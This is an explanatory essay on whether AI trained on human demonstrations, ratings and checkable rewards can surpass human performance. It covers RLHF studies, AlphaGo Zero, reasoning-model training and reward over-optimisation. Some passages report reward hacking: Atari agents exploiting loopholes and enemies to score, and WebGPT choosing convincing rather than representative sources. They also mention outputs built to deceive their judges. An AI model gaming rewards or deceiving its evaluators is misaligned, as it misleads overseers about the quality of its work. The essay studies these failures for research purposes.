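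Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on games and robot tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system. In the racing game Enduro, the system trained on human ratings did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. A car driven at random rarely overtakes another, so the score gave the algorithm little to learn from, whereas raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In the game Q*bert, the system trained on human ratings never learned to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

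The backflip shows that people can teach a skill they can't demonstrate, but not that the result was better than human work. Nobody has the robot's body, so there was no human performance to compare it with. The researchers also gave the ratings themselves.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared models' summaries with the short summaries Reddit users had added to their own posts. The researchers kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, trained models to imitate those summaries, and collected almost 65,000 comparisons from paid raters. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of the two models trained on ratings to the users' summaries 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users, were preferred to the users' summaries 43% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, so denoising alone was not enough to beat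 the users.

The 70% win rate that Cunningham cites is for the larger model trained on ratings. That model had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length reduces its win rate to about 65%.

Cunningham seems right to doubt that the writers and the raters had the same aim. The researchers told raters to judge how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post. The Reddit users had no such instructions and were writing for people who had the post in front of them. For example, a joke at the end of a post about a first date might work well as an ending but summarize the post poorly.

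A test on news articles shows how much this can matter. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the human-written highlights used as reference summaries an average of 5.54, and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The researchers examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10 of the 20, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article. Copying three sentences takes no skill at summarising, so beating these human summaries is weak evidence of that skill.

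*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) offers a fairer comparison. Contractors used a text-based web browser to research questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, then wrote answers with references. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations and fitted a reward model to about 16,000 comparisons between machine-written answers. For each new question, the trained GPT-3 wrote 64 answers and the reward model selected one. Raters preferred the selected answer to one written by a demonstrator 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The instructions for writing and rating stressed very similar criteria, so this preference is less likely to be explained by a difference in aims.

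Selection seems to have made the difference. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across both comparisons, the cloned model without selection would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time.

But WebGPT had 64 attempts at each question, while the demonstrator had one. A demonstrator who wrote 64 answers and submitted the best would presumably improve too. The result therefore shows that ratings can help a system outperform its demonstrators' ordinary work, but not that they can help it outperform the best the demonstrators could do with unlimited time.

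WebGPT also gained more in approval than in accuracy. Its answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators', and Nakano and colleagues found that raters had trouble spotting subtle invented details. References helped raters, because checking a claim against a source is easier than researching it from scratch. But raters also rewarded the model for picking sources they found convincing, whether or not those sources fairly represented the evidence.

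Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers over the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider this comparison less meaningful, partly because many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers.

This evidence doesn't show that ratings are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. The Reddit summarization paper did not test this, because paying contractors to spend as long writing summaries as they had spent rating them would have cost too much. WebGPT's results allow a rough estimate. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where the 68% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.75. If that trend had continued, matching the best of 64 by cloning alone would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations.

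### How much a judge can add by choosing

A simple model shows how far selection can take a system. Suppose that the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, and that a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. If quality and scores are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, a draft with score s has an average quality of ρ · s. The expected quality of the best-scored of n drafts is therefore

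ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws it is 1.77. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best-scored of 16 drafts gains 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations, which takes an average writer to about the 81st percentile. The drafts of a perfect copier vary as much as those of the people it copies, so for a copier this is the 81st percentile of human work.

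| Judge's correlation with quality | How often the judge picks the better of two drafts | Best of 16 drafts | Best of 64 drafts | Drafts needed to reach the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50th percentile | 50th percentile | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81st percentile | 88th percentile | About 1.8 billion |
| 0.7 | 75% | 89th percentile | 95th percentile | About 110,000 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 94th percentile | 98th percentile | About 2,000 |
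| 1 | 100% | 96th percentile | 99th percentile | About 600 |

A judge who picks the better of two drafts only two times in three can still lift an average writer well above most people by choosing from many drafts. But m(n), the expected top score among n drafts, grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 log n. The top 0.1% of writers starts 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the winning draft needs an expected score of 6.18 standard deviations to reach that level, and a score that high turns up about once in billions of drafts. A weak judge therefore makes progress extremely slow even where it sets no strict limit.

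Picking the draft a judge scores highest raises average quality, but any single pick can still be poor. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top-scoring draft of 16 is worse than an average one about a sixth of the time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the point that in creative work, where the judge has only an approximate sense of quality, selection raises expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result.

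Reinforcement learning can get a similar effect without writing billions of drafts for each request, because it makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Choosing the best of n drafts produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original model. The larger model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reached a divergence of 14 from the cloned model, which would correspond to choosing from about 3.3 million drafts per post.

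With a weak judge, reinforcement learning still has to move the system further from its starting point to reach the same quality. In the same simple model, raising quality by g standard deviations takes a divergence of at least g²/(2ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, so halving ρ quadruples the minimum divergence. Reaching the top 0.1% takes a divergence of about 5 with a perfect judge and 19 with a correlation of 0.5.

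All these figures assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to how the system writes or chooses the drafts. In practice, the highest-scoring drafts may be the ones that benefit most from the judge's mistakes, which leads to over-optimisation. They also assume that the drafts vary, but low-temperature sampling gives the judge less variety to choose from. Nakano and colleagues suggest a similar reason why reinforcement learning added little to choosing the best of 64: it had made the model's answers less varied.

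### Leike's case and Wentworth's reply

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation across many fields. Sports spectators can see who is winning even though they couldn't play at that level. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were uninformative, firms that skipped them would do better.

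Leike's most specific example is academic review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, they made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of them.

The committees' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they would have agreed on 62.5% of the papers if each had accepted a quarter of them at random. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right, since reviewers can share a preference for fashionable topics or confident writing.

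Leike also points to mathematics. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects that this example assumes its conclusion. Problems in NP are defined as having solutions that are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy in general. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. There is also no known quick way to verify that the product of two large primes has exactly two prime factors if you see only the product.

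Wentworth also thinks that everyday examples are misleading. People tend to delegate tasks whose results they can check, so those are the tasks that come to mind. They may also overlook many flaws in what they buy. For example, a buyer can give a keyboard an excellent review in the first week because it strains their wrists too slowly for them to notice by then.

One reply is that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible product. A customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can reject it and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. This works if the producer can supply something easy to check and the customer knows which properties to ask about. Wentworth doubts that customers know what to ask about, because non-experts often don't know what could go wrong.

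Leike accepts several exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and work designed to deceive its judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. He also considers it an open question how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, for example when a reviewer assesses code without running it. This matters because raters usually see only an assistant's answer, whereas spectators have a scoreboard and buyers can use the phone.

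Much of the disagreement depends on what the judge has to do. Learning from ratings only requires raters to prefer the better of two answers more often than not, which is much easier than certifying that an answer has no serious flaw. Suppose 5% of the programs a system writes contain a security hole that raters can't see and that is unrelated to anything they can see. The best-rated of 64 programs may be faster and easier to use, but it still has a 5% chance of containing a hole. Leike can therefore be right about average quality even where Wentworth is right about hidden flaws.

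### From proofs to long-term plans

Both sides can find tasks that support their view, and the same task often has parts that are easy to judge and parts that are hard.

Mathematicians write proofs so that others can check them. If a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, including steps that no reader would have thought of. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as a simple example, since a puzzle can take a long time to solve but its solution is trivial to check. A proof in ordinary prose is harder to judge, because it may skip a step that looks obvious but is false. Even with a formal proof, someone has to decide whether it proves the theorem the user wanted.

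If a flood-warning program crashes whenever a river gauge sends a negative number, a rater can check whether a fix stopped the crash by sending the program a negative number. That test doesn't show whether the fix created a new bug elsewhere. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are not good at finding all the bugs in code, but that confirming a bug is much easier once someone has pointed it out. The rater's ability to judge a fix therefore depends partly on what help is available.

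A patient can tell whether medical advice was explained clearly and kindly, but usually not whether the diagnosis was right. Judging that takes much of the knowledge needed to give the advice. Waiting for the result helps less than it does with a bug, because many patients recover after bad advice and some get worse after good advice. If better advice raised the recovery rate from 70% to 80%, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Leike's example of what happens when buyers can't judge quality is food supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients their makers claim.

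Raters can check whether a 50-year flood plan is coherent, stays within its budget and covers every district, but they can't observe how well it will work. Even the results may be little help, because a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in 50 years. A useless barrier could stand for decades without failing. The town will also carry out only one plan, so nobody will see how the rejected ones would have done. Ratings can teach a system to write coherent and complete plans, but they give little information about which of those plans is best.

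### Measuring the gap

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three gaps between judging and producing in language models: between recognising a fact and recalling it, between checking a solution and computing it, and between appreciating work and being able to match it. To measure the first, they trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They repeatedly tested whether the models could give an answer and whether they could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

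The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could give them. At some points, a model judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

In one experiment, however, training made models better at answering a question than at judging answers to it. The researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A human rater might similarly approve an outdated answer they learned years ago.

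GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern when Davidson and colleagues tested them on real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither give nor recognise the most obscure facts, and they could do both with the best-documented ones. Judging was easier only for the facts in between, where the models could recognise answers they couldn't give.

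Under their scoring method, a judge also has to improve along with the system it judges. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so only accuracy above 90% counts as useful. A rater who is right 85% of the time is useful when half the answers are wrong, but when only 10% are wrong, that rater scores worse than accepting every answer.

The gap can reverse on other tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that research usually finds checking easier than producing, but cites one study of test oracles, the rules that determine whether a program's output is correct. In that study, language models were better at writing oracles than at recognising which ones were right. Judging is also difficult when a model has to list every acceptable answer in advance, because models leave some out. A training reward based on the list can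 then treat good answers as mistakes.

These experiments tested models rather than human raters, but reward models are also part of the argument. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why developers get better results by fitting a reward model to ratings and then using reinforcement learning than by training the assistant directly on the same ratings. The extra step's benefit seems odd because a reward model can't contain more information about raters' preferences than the ratings do. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same result under ideal conditions if the reward model and the assistant can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

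Of the explanations tested, the best supported was that judging is simpler to learn than doing. A network may need fewer examples to learn what makes a summary good than to learn how to write one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search for assistants that would satisfy a fairly simple judge. If this explanation is right, training a judge first should help less on tasks where judging well is as complicated as performing well, which may be true of medical advice.

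## The case for leaving human judgement behind through search and checkable results

Without relying on human opinion, a computer can check who won a game of Go, whether a program passes its tests, and whether every step of a formal proof is valid. Developers can use these checks as the training signal, usually called a verifiable or checkable reward. The system then needs no human demonstrations or ratings.

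### Two Go networks

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared learning from people with learning from results. They trained two neural networks of the same design. One was trained on human games from an online server to predict each move and, with much less weight, the winner. The other was part of AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself.

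The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, picking the one a professional had played 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught player was much stronger, and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

The ratings below come from a tournament between versions of the program, including a larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

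| Program | Learned from human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

Google DeepMind (2017) said AlphaGo Zero was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The table supports a weaker claim, since human data did not keep AlphaGo Lee or AlphaGo Master at human level once they also learned from game results.

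Starting from human games may still have made some Go programs weaker. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, and the two used the same learning and search algorithms. Master began with human games, but it also relied on board features its designers had chosen by hand, so the 327-point gap in their Elo ratings isn't due to human data alone.

Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia has invested in Silver's new company, put more of the blame on human data in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They say AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 points to over 5,000 because human data was removed and the system learned purely through self-play. But Master, whose training included human data, had already achieved 1,119 points of the 1,446-point gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues also found that two changes to the network's design each raised its rating by about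 600 points.

### How search improves a player

AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position s and produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of who will win. Choosing the most probable move would give play at about the level of AlphaGo Fan. The program instead uses the network to guide a search, which follows possible continuations of the game. At each point in a continuation, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

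Q(s, a) + c · p(a|s) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, N counts how often it has tried the move, the sum runs over all moves b, and c is a constant. At first the search mostly follows the network's probabilities. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks, and the choice depends more on whether the move has led to good positions. When the search reaches a position it hasn't seen, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move on the way there.

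AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Suppose the network gives a natural-looking move a probability of 70% and an odd one 10%. The search soon finds a strong reply to the natural move and shifts to the odd one. By the end, it has tried the natural move 200 times, the odd one 1,300 times and all the others 100 times. Dividing these counts by 1,600 gives new probabilities, π, of 12.5%, 81.25% and 6.25%.

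The network then trains on what the search found. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training lowers

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a|s)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The second term is the cross-entropy loss of behaviour cloning, with the search in the place of the human demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore still a copier. The proof that a perfect copier is no better than its best demonstrator doesn't hold it back for long, because the next search starts from the improved network and usually finds better moves still.

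If v were badly mistaken, it would steer the search towards bad moves, and the network would learn them. The first term guards against this by training v to predict the actual winner. Silver and colleagues also let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far.

The program rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, and later favoured previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

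### Checkable rewards for language models

A language model can use a simpler version of this loop. It makes many attempts at a task, a computer checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts likelier. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, which the method compares with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task:

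Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes eight fixes for a flood-warning program, and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an A of about 1.73 for each passing fix and about −0.58 for each failing one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

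The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this approach without demonstrations of reasoning. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for following a set layout. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek wrote of the model that "we simply provide it with the right incentives", a passage Silver and Sutton quote. R1-Zero had still learned language and mathematics from human text, and the final model, R1, also used demonstrations and a reward model.

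Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in a formal language, so a computer can check whole proofs and not just final answers. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

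### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's score on a test is its average success rate over all the problems. Suppose that before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and that after training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

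| Attempts at each problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did far better on one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough tries. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and had made them lose some of the rest. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, however, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

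Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles, science and instruction following as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the original was weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, its score over many attempts stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

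Pass@k can overstate a model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming.

It can also understate what training adds. Imagine a proof that takes 100 steps, and a model that gets each step right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. But it would complete a ten-step proof about once in 1,000 attempts, often enough to learn from. If practice on short proofs raised its success on each step to 90%, it would complete the long one about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% a step, it would succeed 37% of the time. Both sides could cite this example, because the original model could already do each step some of the time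 but had almost no chance of completing the proof.

For someone who wants help, whether the ability is new matters less than it may seem. A councillor who asks once and can't check the reply benefits from greater reliability either way. But a mathematician with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and keep one that passes, so a narrower range of attempts is a loss for them.

### Open problems solved in 2026

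The strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond people comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Some forecasters had expected it to remain unproved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

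The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers to confirm the reasoning. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

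No rater could have established by reading that the proof had no errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found none. But Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove, so mathematicians knew the proof was right before they understood it.

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) explains that the exponent describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices (square grids of numbers) get larger. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by eight. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the width multiplies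 the work by about 4.8.

By 2024, decades of research had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI's model found a way to reach 9/4 in October, and several mathematicians have since proved that part in their own ways. The November proof shows that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean. An expert asked to rate 9/4 without a proof might well have marked it down. A proof checker's result does not depend on what experts expect, and Silver and Sutton claim this advantage for rewards based on results.

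Alpöge says he chose the approach to his proof and combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then went far ahead of him, partly in areas of mathematics he had not mastered. OpenAI's results generally involved less human guidance. In October it published 722 manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of computing each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some manuscripts lacked computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI withdrew three of these after finding a sign error.

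By 2024, Cunningham had found no clear case of a question that only a language model could answer, but there are now many. They pass even the super-strong comparison, which is with the best person on each question, because nobody had solved these problems. A system that starts from human data can therefore exceed every human at some tasks.

The results don't establish that demonstrations and ratings would have been enough, because checkable rewards and searching through many attempts and checking them may also have contributed. To separate these contributions, someone would have to train the same model on human data alone and test it on the same problems, much as Silver and colleagues did for Go.

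### Which kinds of help a computer can check

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. The table compares it with other things a user might ask for.

| Request | What a computer can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Every step | Whether this is the theorem the user wanted |
| Solve a problem with a known answer | The final answer | Faulty reasoning that reached it |
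| Fix a flood-warning program | Whether it passes the tests | Bugs that the tests don't cover |
| Design a flood barrier | How it performs in a simulation | Ways in which the real river differs |
| Summarise a flood report | Whether the figures match the report | Whether the emphasis suits the reader |

Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated tasks for AI agents among the tasks that have no exact check, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their value can depend on context or long-term consequences. Developers can use language models to judge this work, but the scores are again only estimates of what people want. Improvement on checkable tasks may carry over to this work, but the checks can't measure whether it does.

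Some results are easy to recognise but slow, expensive or dangerous to obtain. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and losing a game did almost no harm. In a discussion reported by Harris, the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that trial and error works well when experiments are fast and essentially free, but that experiments on physical systems take time and money. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of controlling the magnets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a wrong move could send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method suits situations where a system can learn from small mistakes.

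Silver has nevertheless set out to build a general system without human data. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which is valued at $5 billion according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Huang and Lin summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to learn everything from motor skills to science through the consequences of its own actions in an environment built to teach it. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, a company with the related aim of building agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind, still expect language models to achieve a great deal.

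Go is an encouraging precedent for Silver's plan, but AlphaGo Zero had advantages that a general assistant would lack. It had the exact rules, could simulate any line of play, and always learned who had won. It also never had to understand a person. A system with no human data might discover a great deal about rivers and still be unable to read the councillor's request. It could not learn what a councillor needs to know by studying how water behaves.

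Silver and Sutton's own proposal for useful assistants keeps a role for human judgement. A user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate and sleep. The system would then use the user's reported satisfaction to adjust which measurements counted. People would no longer judge each piece of advice before anyone had tried it, but they would still decide what the system should achieve.

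## How far a learned reward can be pushed before it misleads

No computer can check whether a flood summary suits its reader, so developers train for that kind of quality with a reward model fitted to ratings of ordinary work. If the training succeeds, the system starts to write better summaries than any the raters saw, and the reward model has to score work unlike its examples. How much ratings can improve the system depends on whether those scores are still accurate.

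### Learning a goal from poor play

There is evidence from video games that they can be. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which starts from several poor attempts at a task and a ranking of them from worst to best. For each Atari game, they recorded 12 attempts by partly trained programs and ranked them by score. A neural network then learned to give each moment of play, s, a reward r(s), using the Bradley–Terry formula with sums in place of single scores:

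P(recording B ranks above recording A) = σ( Σ r(s) over B − Σ r(s) over A )

The researchers hid the on-screen score and the number of lives left, so the network had to rely on other signs of good play. A new program then learned the game by reinforcement learning with the learned reward r. T-REX is designed to learn what separates the better recordings from the worse ones and go further in that direction, whereas behaviour cloning would have aimed to reproduce the recordings. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, although no recording had got that far.

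Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator. In the Atari tests, they then made the clone act at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They assumed that noisier play is worse, which gave them a ranking for the method to learn from.

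| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

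T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they slightly overstate how well both methods work, since a developer without the real score couldn't tell which run was best.

A program can score well even when its learned reward is a poor measure of better play. In Q*bert, T-REX's reward matched the real score poorly, but the program found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. D-REX exploited a known loophole in Q*bert that allows almost unlimited points. In Pong, T-REX's reward was higher for long, close games. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, however, the learned reward tracked the real score well beyond the demonstrations.

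T-REX also learned successfully from recordings of human novices in three of five games. In Video Pinball it scored about 20,000, while the best novice scored 4,210. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze and balance several goals.

When paid online workers ranked the original recordings in pairs, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The workers' majority choice was right for only 63% of the Beam Rider pairs they could decide, yet T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration's score. In Enduro, the majority was right for 59%, and T-REX scored almost nothing.

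All these demonstrations left a lot of room for improvement, which matters for the theory too. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a system is certain to beat its demonstrator if

J* − J_D > δ + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here J* is the total reward from the best possible play and J_D is the demonstrator's average. The learned reward is wrong by at most e at any moment, and δ measures how far the system's play departs from the best play. The number γ, just below 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, e is 0.01 and δ is close to zero, the right-hand side is about 2. The theorem then guarantees an improvement on a novice who falls 5 points short of the best play, but not on an expert who falls 1 point short. The system might still beat the expert, but the theorem would guarantee this only if the learned reward were more accurate.

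*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, raises two objections. The first is that adding noise may not make performance steadily worse in more complex tasks. Random changes to a flood summary would produce misspellings and broken sentences. A reward model could learn from them to dislike errors without learning what makes one clean summary more useful than another. The second objection is that both methods set the reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the new program may reach situations that the demonstrations never covered.

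### The rise and fall of real quality

Measuring where a learned reward goes wrong takes many judgements of real quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold score of its answers.

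At first both scores rose. Past a certain point the gold score fell while the smaller model's score continued to climb, which is over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

Choosing the best of n answers: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. R is measured from the starting model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

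The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers, and the gain there is 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gain of only 1.16, so the extra answers make the chosen one worse.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. Gao and colleagues found that they could keep a the same for reward models of every size, while b shrank as the models got larger. The next table uses a = 1 and two illustrative values of b.

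| d | KL divergence | Gain with a smaller reward model (b = 0.4) | Gain with a larger reward model (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 | 3.09 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 | 2.81 |
| 30 | 900 | −10.8 | −0.6 |

With the larger reward model, the system can move more than twice as far from its starting point before quality peaks, and the maximum gain rises from 1.79 to 3.09. But if the formula holds at greater distances, optimising far enough against either reward model makes the system worse than it was at the start.

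More ratings also helped, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the assistant larger had less effect on the risk of the reward misleading it. A 6-billion-parameter assistant improved less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

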